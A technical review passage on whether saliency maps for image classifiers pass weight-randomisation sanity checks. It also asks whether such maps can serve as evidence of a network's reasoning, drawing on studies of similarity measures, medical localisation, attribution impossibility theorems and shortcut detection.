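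Blurring hardly alters a smooth patch, so any map that marks edges has an advantage here, even if it ignores the network. Including an edge detector would have shown how large this advantage is, but Binder and colleagues did not do so. They acknowledge that the altered images are partly implausible and that a different alteration could give different results. Padmanabhan and colleagues also cite work that found such measures of faithfulness unreliable. The conflict between the two tests alone therefore doesn't show which one is at fault, but Binder and colleagues identify specific problems with randomisation.

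### Noise lowers the similarity

Binder and colleagues prove that, among pairs of maps with zero or positive covariance, expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero, as it is for random noise. The same holds for rank correlation.

Suppose a method adds fresh random noise to the output of an edge detector. If the edges have a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 9, two maps of the same image have a covariance of 1 and variances of 10. The structure factor of the SSIM, ignoring its small constant, is then

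$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{v_A+v_B}=\frac{2\times 1}{10+10}=0.1$$

The ordinary correlation is also 0.1. Without the noise, both correlations would be 1. The method never uses a network, but a tester who compared its maps before and after randomisation would conclude that they depend strongly on the weights.

Gradients in deep ReLU networks vary so sharply from pixel to pixel that they resemble noise. The same network and image always give the same gradient, but new weights produce an unrelated pattern. The similarity between the maps before and after randomisation therefore falls whether or not the original map contained anything useful.

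Measuring the squared difference between the maps does not solve the problem. If two unrelated maps each have a mean of zero and a mean square of 1, their average squared difference is 2. The gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to this value, but noise and a noise-free map that changed completely with the weights should both produce the same value.

The scaling matters too. Adebayo and colleagues divided each map by its largest absolute score, which depends on a single pixel. If that score alone rises from 10 to 20, every other score in the scaled map is halved. Binder and colleagues divided by the square root of the mean square, which depends on all the pixels. Their scaling also keeps zero as the score for "no contribution".

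Unrelated noise lowers the similarity between a method's maps before and after randomisation. This can make a method pass the test, but it can't explain a failure such as that of guided backpropagation, whose maps stay highly similar.

### What survives in the network

The lake in Binder and colleagues' golf photograph stayed blank in the saliency map because the trained lower layers did not respond to it. In a network with shortcut connections, even the output can stay much the same after randomisation.

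Suppose a shortcut contributes 9 to a logit and the weighted layers beside it contribute 1. If new random weights change the 1 to −0.5, the logit falls only from 10 to 8.5. An accurate map should change little, because nine-tenths of the original logit came through the shortcut.

Binder and colleagues found this effect in ResNet-34. They randomised its last convolutional layer and compared the logits of all 1,000 classes before and after, for three photographs. The two sets were clearly correlated. They then separated the relevance in the LRP map that passed through the shortcut from that which passed through the weighted layers. The shortcut relevance hardly changed. The relevance from the weighted layers changed a great deal but was weaker, so the complete map looked almost the same.

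This is a good argument against treating a small change as a failure when only one layer is random. It is much weaker at the end of a cascade, where the shortcuts carry the outputs of layers that are also random. It also can't explain the results on VGG-16, which has no shortcuts.

Their theorem about strong and weak activations does apply to VGG-16, but its force depends on how many there are of each. Let every strong input be at least $K$ times as large as any weak one, and let there be $n_S$ weak inputs and $n_L$ strong ones. The chance that the weak inputs' total contribution matches or exceeds a positive total from the strong ones is at most

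$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right)$$

For $K=10$, this limit rises from about 3 per cent with equal numbers to 9 per cent if there are nine times as many weak inputs, and to 25 per cent if there are a hundred times as many. A large, faint background can therefore outweigh a small, bright object fairly often. Binder and colleagues estimated the probabilities from the activations of three trained networks and report that they were small.

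Binder and colleagues propose leaving out areas that the lower layers do not respond to, and subtracting the part of the map that comes through shortcut connections. Both changes would make the comparison fairer, but they depend on the architecture, whereas the original test works for any network. Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour changes, but they object to ranking methods by how much the explanation changes. They would use the result only to decide whether randomisation had an effect.

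### When both networks should highlight the same object

The choice of images can also make the maps similar. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit. If a random network responds to the digit at all, accurate maps of the random and trained networks will both show the digit. Many ImageNet photographs similarly show one centred object.

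In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the tester uses. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average the difference between the maps over several tasks:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t \big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t\mid X=x)$$

Here $S(x;M_t)$ is the map of image $x$ for a network trained on task $t$, and $S(x;M')$ is the map for a random network. The last factor is the probability that an image like $x$ came from task $t$.

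They constructed tasks in which the right answer was not simply "the object". In the simplest one, they deleted the bottom half of each MNIST digit with probability 1/2 and trained a network to recognise which images were incomplete. If this task and ordinary digit recognition are equally common, an intact digit comes from the new task with probability 1/3 and from ordinary recognition with probability 2/3, because only half the images in the new task are intact. Guided backpropagation's maps hardly differed from those of a random network for ordinary digit recognition, but they differed clearly for the new task, so the average difference across the two tasks was not zero.

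The second set of tasks used digits with a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing added. One network learned to identify the added shape, if any, and another to identify the digit, each with 99 per cent accuracy on new images. The maps from both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

For the third task, Yona and Greenfeld put two small photographs next to each other. One came from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, and the other from a group that included baboon and payphone. The correct label was always the class of the photograph from the first group, which could be on either side. They took a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on these pairs until it was right about 77 per cent of the time. Its maps highlighted the espresso and left out the baboon. Before the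 extra training, its maps highlighted both photographs, as did those of a random network. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient again gave the same result.

Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient to guided backpropagation. They show only example maps, with no similarity scores, but the changes are large enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation does not depend on the model at all. The result also fits the theory of the backward ReLU, in which training changes which patches reach the map.

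However, these experiments always compare different networks. No image contains two possible answers for the same network, such as an espresso next to a banana. With such an image, a tester could compute a map for each object without changing the weights. If guided backpropagation highlighted both objects in both maps, it would be useless for explaining the network's choice between them, even though it passed all three of the constructed tasks.

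The revised criterion is also very easy to meet, since a clear change on one task is usually enough. Yona and Greenfeld themselves suspect that a carefully controlled randomisation test is too weak to distinguish between the available methods, and they suggest comparing methods on a specific task instead.

Noise could partly explain why the gradient maps changed while the guided maps didn't, even though the task was the same for both methods in 2018. If the correct map is the same for both networks, only a method with little noise will return similar maps for them.

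### Two revised tests

In 2019, Gupta and Arora called for checks that disrupt the network less. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, kept the randomisation but changed how they carried it out and measured the result. Leander Weber and Sebastian Lapuschkin worked on both this paper and the critique by Binder and colleagues.

Hedström and colleagues randomised the layers from the input upward. The first step replaces the filters applied to the pixels, so no trained activations remain to shape the maps. The order makes no difference once every layer is random.

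Their first test, Smooth MPRT, reduces the noise in the maps before comparing them. It makes $N$ slightly noisy copies of the image, averages the maps for the trained network, does the same for the randomised one, and compares the two averages:

$$q=\rho\left(\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}e(x+g_n),\;\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\hat e(x+g_n)\right)$$

Here $e$ and $\hat e$ are the maps before and after randomisation, $g_n$ is the noise added to copy $n$, and $\rho$ is a similarity measure. They recommend 50 copies because using more changed the results little.

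On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, averaging greatly increased the SSIM for gradient-based methods and hardly changed it for guided backpropagation or LRP with the z-plus rule. This supports the argument that noise had made the gradient look more sensitive to weight randomisation than it is. But the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If noise were the main reason for these gaps, averaging should have narrowed them more.

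The averaging also changes which method is being tested. When it is applied to the plain gradient, the new score describes SmoothGrad, and someone who uses single gradient maps would still want to know how those behave.

Their second test, Efficient MPRT, does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores in each map into bins, as in a histogram, and calculates the entropy $\xi$, which is low when most scores fall into a few bins and high when they spread evenly. The result is the relative increase in entropy after full randomisation:

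$$q=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)},\qquad \xi(e)=-\sum_{b}p_b\log p_b$$

Here $p_b$ is the share of scores in bin $b$. Suppose a map has ten pixels, with eight scores in one bin and two in another. Its entropy is 0.50. If randomisation spreads the scores evenly over five bins, the entropy rises to 1.61 and the result is 2.2. A map that is pure noise before and after randomisation has about the same entropy in both cases, so its result is near zero and it no longer passes.

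Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with ImageNet, and on a small network with MNIST and Fashion MNIST. No method did best on every task, and none reached the entropy of random scores after full randomisation. The researchers conclude that all the methods perform poorly in absolute terms.

That conclusion assumes that random scores are the right target. Random filters still respond to bright patches, so an accurate map of a randomised network should retain some of the image's structure.

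Another drawback of entropy is that it ignores position. If randomisation moves the high scores from the bird to the branch without changing their values, the entropy stays the same and the result is zero, as it is for an edge detector. A completely flat map gets −1, the lowest possible result, because all its scores fall into one bin and its entropy is therefore zero. Yet a flat map can be accurate, as LIME's and KernelSHAP's maps of the randomised ResNet-50 may have been.

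### Different measures, different verdicts

The verdict on a saliency method can depend heavily on the similarity measure. SplitLRP, for example, clearly failed by rank correlation and HOG similarity, but a tester who used SSIM alone would have preferred it to DeepLIFT.

Such reversals follow from how the measures are defined. The table shows each measure's result for four simple changes to a map, assuming the constants in the SSIM are negligible.

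| Effect of randomisation on the map | Signed rank | Absolute rank | HOG | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fresh noise replaces it | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Every sign reverses | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 to 1 |
| Every score shrinks to a tenth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.04 to 0.20 |

The SSIM varies in the last two rows because it depends on the average score in each patch. When every sign reverses, the SSIM is −1 for a patch whose scores average zero, but 1 for a patch with a clearly positive average, because its brightness and structure factors both become −1 and multiply to 1.

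Even two kinds of correlation can give different results. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran a cascade on a vision transformer called HiT. When the final classifying layer was randomised, the rank correlation between the maps fell more steeply than the Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks. A few very high scores can keep the Pearson correlation high even when the other scores change order. If four pixels score 10, 3, 2 and 1 before randomisation and 10, 1, 2 and 3 afterwards, the Pearson correlation is 0.92 and the rank correlation is 0.20. A user who looks only at the brightest spot would see no change, so the Pearson correlation better matches what that user sees.

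Maps that use no network are a useful check on the tests themselves. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) includes two in a comparison of methods for video classifiers. One always highlights the centre, and the other consists of random scores. The centre map is identical before and after the weights are randomised, so the correlation is exactly 1 and it must fail the weight randomisation test. Random scores pass if the software draws new ones each time, but fail if it reuses the same random seed, because the scores then stay the same.

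Trędowicz and colleagues used these controls in a test that alters the video. They revealed the highest-scoring regions first in one run, removed them first in another, and measured the gap between the areas under the two probability curves, where a larger gap is better. On clips of people handling objects, the centre map got 0.101, about half of Integrated Gradients' 0.205, while random scores got −0.031. The centre map can therefore look moderately good on a test that changes the input, and random scores can look perfect on one that changes the weights. Using both tests would expose both controls, at least on these clips.

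A tester can also detect fresh noise by running the method twice on the unchanged trained network. If the two maps are already unrelated, a low correlation after randomisation isn't evidence that the weights had any effect. The plain gradient would return the same map both times, so the tester would have to alter the image slightly before the second run.

### The routes change more than the maps

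Similar maps can come from very different calculations, as Zimmermann and colleagues found when they compared the routes of the backward pass. Let $\Pi_A(\zeta)$ and $\Pi_B(\zeta)$ be the probabilities of route $\zeta$ in two networks. The Hellinger distance between them is

$$H=\sqrt{1-\sum_\zeta\sqrt{\Pi_A(\zeta)\,\Pi_B(\zeta)}}$$

The sum measures the overlap between the two sets of probabilities, from 0 to 1.

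Consider a network with two pixels and two hidden units, A and B.

| Route | Trained network | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 through A | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Pixel 1 through B | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Pixel 2 through A | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Pixel 2 through B | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Each pair of probabilities multiplies to 0.04, whose square root is 0.2. The overlap is therefore 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, and the distance is √0.2, or about 0.45. But if the map adds up the routes to each pixel, both pixels get 0.5 in both networks, and the two maps are identical.

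The cascade approached the distance between two fully random networks. That distance is below 1 because some routes stop early, at units that are inactive in both networks. Among routes that reach the input, the distance was about 1.

Zimmermann and colleagues also checked whether the images whose routes changed most were those whose maps changed most. They correlated the distance with the similarity of the gradient or alpha-beta maps across images, and the rank correlations all lay between -0.19 and 0.19. The change in an image's routes therefore barely predicts the change in its map. The low correlation may partly reflect how uniform the distances were, since there is little variation to correlate if nearly every image has a distance close to the maximum.

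Moderate changes in each layer of a deep network are also enough to produce a large distance between whole routes. If the probabilities at every step overlap by 0.8, the overlap for routes of sixteen steps is 0.8¹⁶, or about 0.03, and the distance is 0.99.

The distance can be large even between networks that behave identically. If we exchange two hidden units together with all their weights, the network's outputs stay exactly the same, but the routes have different names. In the table, exchanging units A and B turns the first column into the second. A large distance therefore shows that the calculation runs through different units, which doesn't necessarily mean that the network has lost learned knowledge.

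Zimmermann and colleagues still regard the maps as failures, and someone who sees only the map can't recover the routes from it. They report that, on each network, the distance also distinguished same-class image pairs from different-class pairs for at least one of their two backward games, but they consider its practical value unproven.

### Which verdicts survive

The case against the z-plus rule is the strongest. Sixt and colleagues tried different starting vectors without randomising any weights, and the choice of vector made almost no difference to the maps. A centred object can't explain that result.

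Theory and Nie and colleagues' results from partly trained networks both support the claim that guided backpropagation is nearly insensitive to the upper layers. A user can't rely on its maps to show why the network preferred one class to another. But the maps did change with Yona and Greenfeld's tasks and with the lower layers in the later experiments. Adebayo and colleagues' description of some methods as independent of both the model and the process that generated the data is therefore too strong for guided backpropagation.

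The plain gradient still passes in the limited sense that its maps depend on the weights, which is clear from its definition. But its low similarity scores do not make it better than a less noisy method, so ranking methods by SSIM or correlation does not rank them by quality.

The test gives no single result for Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, because randomising the weights changes their signed scores but often leaves the outline visible in an unsigned picture. The alpha-beta rule's score of 0.454 on ViT-B/16 is hard to interpret because it has no baseline like the one Sundararajan and Taly calculated from random vectors, and because the test left some of the network's trained weights in place. The score shows that the maps kept some of their structure, but not how much of that is due to the rule itself.

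## Can a map be used as evidence about a model's reasoning?

Suppose a network classifies a chest X-ray as pneumonia, and the saliency map is bright over a cloudy patch in the left lung. The map is stronger evidence that the network recognised pneumonia from that patch the less likely the same map would have been if the network had used something else.

Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let $M$ be the observation that the map is bright on the lesion:

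$$\frac{P(\text{used}\mid M)}{P(\text{not used}\mid M)}=\frac{P(\text{used})}{P(\text{not used})}\times\frac{P(M\mid \text{used})}{P(M\mid \text{not used})}$$

If a method draws the same map whatever the weights are, as an edge detector does, the map is equally likely whether or not the network used the lesion, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Someone who put the chance that the network used the lesion at 50 per cent before seeing the map should still put it at 50 per cent.

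A method must therefore respond to the weights for its maps to support the conclusion, but that isn't enough. The user rarely wants to rule out a random network, which would usually be obvious from its wrong predictions. The more worrying possibility is a well-trained network that relies on something irrelevant, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray. The table gives invented probabilities that the map is bright on the lesion.

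| Method | Network that uses the lesion | Network that uses the tag | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Object finder | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| Accurate method | 80% | 20% | 10% |

With the accurate method, the fraction is 80/20 = 4, so a bright lesion raises the probability that the network uses the lesion from 50 to 80 per cent. The object finder marks whatever the trained filters respond to, even if those features don't affect the output. It therefore passes the weight randomisation test, but its maps can't distinguish a network that uses the lesion from one that uses the tag. Grad-CAM behaved like an object finder when it highlighted objects in rows of the image that Taimeskhanov and colleagues' network could not use.

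In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) made two maps of each Fashion MNIST image, one with a network trained on clothes and one with a network trained on handwritten digits. For Integrated Gradients, the two maps had an average SSIM of 0.69, although their rank correlation was about zero. The SSIM was much the same when the second network had been trained to tell birds from dogs. The outline of a shirt in such a map is therefore little evidence that the network had learned anything about shirts.

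"The network used the lesion" can also mean several things, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | What would test it |
|---|---|
| The bright area is where the lesion is | A doctor's outline of the lesion |
| The pixels there affect the output | The change in the output when those pixels change |
| They favour pneumonia over another diagnosis | The change in the difference between the two logits |
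| The network relies on a shortcut, such as a tag | The predictions for the same images with and without the tag |

### Finding the lesion

Medical researchers often use saliency maps to show where a disease is. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight saliency methods on two sets of chest X-rays. One had 10,675 images, with outlines of any pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). The other had 14,863 images, with boxes around any areas of pneumonia. The results below are for Inception v3 networks trained to detect each condition.

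Arun and colleagues treated each pixel's score as a guess about whether the pixel belonged to the diseased region. A pixel counts as marked if its score is above a threshold. Precision is the share of marked pixels that lie inside the region, and recall is the share of the region that is marked. Lowering the threshold step by step traces a curve of precision against recall, and the area under the curve is 1 for a perfect map.

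| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| XRAI (best saliency method) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients (worst) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of the known outlines or boxes | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average outline is the same for every patient and uses neither the patient's X-ray nor the classifier. Even so, only XRAI did significantly better than it on both data sets. Disease is more common in some parts of the chest than in others, so a picture of the usual location gets a respectable score.

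Arun and colleagues also measured how well maps from networks with random weights located the disease. On the pneumonia images, SmoothGrad and smoothed Integrated Gradients did significantly better with random weights than with trained ones. Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did about equally well with either. A lesion highlighted by any of these four methods would therefore not even be evidence that the network had been trained. The plain gradient, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and XRAI located pneumonia better after training.

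XRAI, which ranks whole regions of an image by their Integrated Gradients scores, located disease best on both data sets but failed the weight randomisation test on both. It also had the most repeatable maps. When Arun and colleagues trained two networks in the same way, the SSIM between their XRAI maps was 0.643 for pneumothorax and 0.836 for pneumonia, compared with 0.176 and 0.270 for SmoothGrad. But an edge detector would score 1 on this measure, so maps can be highly repeatable because they don't depend on the network.

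Five of the eight methods failed the randomisation test on pneumothorax and two failed on pneumonia. Guided backpropagation passed both times, contrary to its reputation, while the plain gradient failed on pneumothorax. The pass criterion may explain this. A method passed if randomising the whole network changed its maps more than switching to a different patient did in the trained network. Chest X-rays resemble one another, so a method that draws clear outlines may give similar maps for different patients, which makes the test easier to pass than it is for noisy gradient maps, which have little in common from one patient to the next.

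*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) is a more recent audit of eleven networks, five attribution methods and three data sets. If a doctor's outline contains 500 pixels, the audit takes the 500 highest-scoring pixels in the map and calculates the share that lies inside the outline. A random ranking would on average get a share equal to the fraction of the image that the outline covers, which the table gives for comparison.

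| Images | Area inside the outlines | Top pixels inside the outlines (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 29.7% | 29.3–45.8% |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 18.1% | 19.5–37.7% |
| Pneumothorax X-rays | 1.4% | 0.9–3.3% |

The best score for pets is about fourteen times the best score for pneumothorax, mostly because pets are larger targets. Compared with chance, the best pneumothorax result is higher, at 2.4 times the random level against 1.5 for pets. It is still useless for finding the disease, since about 97 per cent of the top pixels lie outside the outline. Yet the best classifiers had an AUC of 0.87, meaning they would rank a random patient with a pneumothorax above a random patient without one 87 per cent of the time.

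Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may use cues outside the outlined areas. The low scores can't establish this, because the maps could also misrepresent a network that does use the pneumothorax. Cedro and Chlebus also say that small outlines make the scores sensitive to small errors. Pretraining a network on other images made its maps depend more on the learned weights, but did not consistently improve localisation.

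A high localisation score is just as ambiguous. Arun and colleagues point out that a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax, also indicates that the patient has one. If a network relies on the tube, an accurate map marks the tube and scores worse than an inaccurate map that marks the edges of the collapsed lung, because much of the tube lies outside the outlined area. Choosing methods by localisation can therefore favour those that draw objects. For example, a version of the alpha-beta rule located objects best on ViT-B/16 in the comparison by Zimmermann and colleagues. The alpha-beta rule also kept more of its map after randomisation than the other standard methods on that network.

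Human ratings don't solve this problem. Arun and colleagues cite a study in which eye specialists rated guided backpropagation highly as an explanation method. Arun and colleagues recommend a network trained to locate disease for someone who only wants to know where it is.

### Which pixels affect the output?

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two conclusions many users draw from Integrated Gradients scores are not generally valid: that a positive score means increasing the feature would increase the output, and that a score of zero means the feature doesn't matter.

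A model with a single input is enough to show why. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0. The table gives the outputs of four models at three points. Each model's output follows a straight line from one point to the next, and the last line continues beyond 1.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Score | Effect of raising the input slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
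| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No change |
| D | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | Output rises |

Because Integrated Gradients is complete, the score of a single input is the output at 1 minus the output at 0. Models A, B and C get the same score but respond in three different ways to a small change in the input. Models A and D are identical above 0.5 but get different scores because they differ near the baseline.

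The theorem covers any method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients meets both conditions, as does SHAP, the family of Shapley-value methods that includes KernelSHAP. The proof also makes two assumptions:

- The feature can take a range of values around its present one, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the small range that the user is asking about. A black baseline usually does.
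- The possible models include some that behave in any chosen way near the image and follow simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this, but linear models can't.

Suppose a user wants to decide from the scores whether a network responds to small changes in a pixel. Let sensitivity be the test's lowest chance of a correct "yes" across all the networks that respond, and specificity its lowest chance of a correct "no" across all those that don't. The theorem states that

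$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip correctly identifies responsive networks half the time and unresponsive networks half the time, and no test based on the scores can guarantee a higher rate for both. If a test recognises every responsive network at least 90 per cent of the time, there are unresponsive networks that it correctly identifies no more than about 10 per cent of the time.

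Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both of the theorem's requirements, but their scores still don't determine how the model behaves near the image. The theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's description of it, which is that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show whether the scores are informative about most models. Bilodeau and colleagues also consider the simple family $f(x)=ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. For $n=2$, an input of 1, and a baseline distribution with mean 0 and mean square 0.6, the score is $0.4a-1$ and the slope at the input is $2a-1$. These have opposite signs when $a$ lies between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens in about 30 per cent of draws.

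They then tested trained networks on eight data sets, with ten networks and 20 examples for each. The questions included whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but all five methods were close to guessing on images. The image experiment treated each pixel as a separate feature and sampled ten pixels per image, so it is weak evidence about whether a map can identify a whole lesion.

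The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently small change to one pixel, the gradient always distinguishes a responsive model from an unresponsive one, which follows from the definition of a derivative. But removing a lesion is a large change to many pixels at once, so this result doesn't cover it.

Even for very simple models, scores for individual pixels can fail to predict the effect of removing parts of an image. Suppose a network outputs 1 if both halves of a lesion's border are visible and 0 otherwise. Removing either half or both lowers the output by 1. If each half gets a score of 1, the scores add up to 2, which overstates the effect of removing both. If each gets 0.5, the sum is right, but each score understates the effect of removing that half alone. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves an impossibility result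 for simple functions with one group of related features, and recommends scoring groups. In this example, a single score of 1 for the whole border correctly predicts the effect of removing it.

### Why one class and not another?

Pixels can raise the logit for pneumonia without helping to distinguish it from another diagnosis. If a cloudy patch adds 3 to both the pneumonia logit and the heart failure logit, the difference between them stays the same, but a map of the pneumonia logit would still be bright on the patch.

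Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that someone can alter a network's input gradients without changing its predictions. The softmax function provides a simple way to do this. Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit gives

$$\frac{e^{S_c(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)+g(x)}}=\frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}}$$

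Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $e^{g(x)}$. This factor cancels, so every probability stays the same for every image, but the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of $g$.

For example, let the logits for cat and dog be $2x_1+x_2$ and $x_1$. The gradient map for cat is (2, 1). Adding $-2x_1+5x_2$ to both logits changes them to $6x_2$ and $-x_1+5x_2$, and changes the cat map to (0, 6). The first pixel now seems irrelevant, although the two networks give the same probabilities for every input.

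The weight randomisation test cannot detect this, because the altered map also depends on the weights and would change if they were randomised. Ordinary training does not determine which $g$ the network ends up with, because the usual classification loss depends only on the probabilities and so is the same for every $g$.

Explaining the difference between two logits avoids the problem. In the example, the cat logit minus the dog logit is $x_1+x_2$ both before and after the change, so its gradient is (1, 1) in both networks. A map of this difference also explains why the network preferred cat to dog, which a map of the cat logit alone does not. But guided maps and z-plus maps would gain little, since they hardly differ between classes.

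Other manipulations don't rely on the softmax. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which adversarial changes produced arbitrary maps while barely changing the prediction. A company that wanted its model to look trustworthy could therefore supply maps that highlight the right organ. An auditor would need access to the model to find out whether that organ affected its predictions.

### Can users spot a shortcut?

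In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues deliberately gave a network a shortcut by placing every bird in the training set in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network classified 97 per cent of skies and forests correctly with no animal in the picture, so it had learned to use the background.

They made maps with fifteen methods and compared each with the same method's map of the background alone, with the animal's area left blank. The SSIM ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, and they conclude that the methods can diagnose this shortcut. But the two images are identical outside the animal, so an edge detector would also give similar maps there. Guided backpropagation scored 0.82, almost the same as the plain gradient's 0.83. Showing that the maps reveal the shortcut would also require scores from a network that had learned to recognise the animals.

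The study also included 54 people, who acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the network's predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The table gives the median ratings.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
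| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most participants noticed that the maps of the background-reliant model did not highlight what they expected. Ratings for that model fell when participants saw gradient or SmoothGrad maps, but they varied widely, and some people still recommended it. Participants rejected the model with wrong labels more firmly, mainly because its predictions were wrong. They rejected a model with a random output layer for the same reason, and rarely because of its maps. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people may rely more on maps when they can't judge the predictions themselves.

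The maps would not have helped much in detecting the wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues compared a network trained on the correct label for an image with one trained on the wrong label. The two networks' maps of that image had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.73 to 0.99.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) compared networks that relied on a shortcut with networks that did not. In one task, the networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, and the shortcut was a hospital tag on the images of children before puberty. Similar experiments used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

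The next table covers images that contain the tag. Each pair of numbers gives the SSIM between the map and a mask that marks only the tag, first for a network that relies on the tag and then for one that doesn't.

| Method | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
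| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The evidence is the difference between the two numbers in each pair, although the first number alone seems encouraging. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps matched the tag slightly better when the network ignored it than when the network used it. A user who saw the tag highlighted could easily mistake a sound network for one that relies on the tag.

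Guided backpropagation separated the two networks better than the other methods on the knees and dogs, and almost as well as Integrated Gradients on the hands. This is surprising for a method that largely ignores the upper layers. The lower layers may have learned to respond to the tag, which would change the guided maps. Noise may also have lowered the SSIM of the other methods. In either case, a method that fails the weight randomisation test can still be useful for some comparisons between trained networks.

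A user who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without it, where a map can't highlight it. For these images, the SSIM between the maps of the two networks was 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation and 0.32 to 0.42 for the other methods. The lower values don't show that a network uses a shortcut, because noisy maps can differ that much between two networks trained in the same way, as the SmoothGrad results on chest X-rays illustrate. The user would also normally have only one network to look at.

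Adebayo and colleagues also used a blurred background as the shortcut, and it was hard to detect with any of the attribution methods. Even a correct map could only mark the background as important, without showing whether the network responded to the blur, the colour or the objects there.

They then asked 200 people to rate dog classifiers, again from 1 to 5. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one of two randomly assigned groups about possible shortcuts. For the model with a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants had been warned. SmoothGrad therefore made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the model.

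Only one group rejected it, with a median rating of 2. That group had been warned and used TCAV, which measures how much a network responds to a concept the user chooses, such as "tag". Users can test a specific suspicion directly with TCAV, whereas with a saliency map they have to work out what a bright area means.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure for comparing types of explanation when the shortcut is unknown and argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective at detecting it. A measurable difference between the explanations of sound and faulty networks would be useful, but it would not by itself let a person recognise the fault from one network's maps.

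### Checking a suspicion by changing the image

A more defensible use of saliency maps is to suggest what to test. In a well-known example that Adebayo and colleagues cite, LIME maps indicated that a network recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Zimmermann and colleagues mention recent work that uses attributions to find and correct shortcuts in vision models. The map need not be proof in such cases, provided someone then tests the suspicion on the model itself.

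For visible shortcuts, the 2022 study recommends starting with images that contain the suspected feature and making maps for the class associated with it. To check whether the network relies on the feature, Adebayo and colleagues add it to images that lack it and that the network assigns to another class. The spurious score is the share of these images that switch to the feature's class. If adding a tag to 200 hand X-rays switches 180 of them to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. The researchers counted a network as reliant if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every class and shortcut tested.

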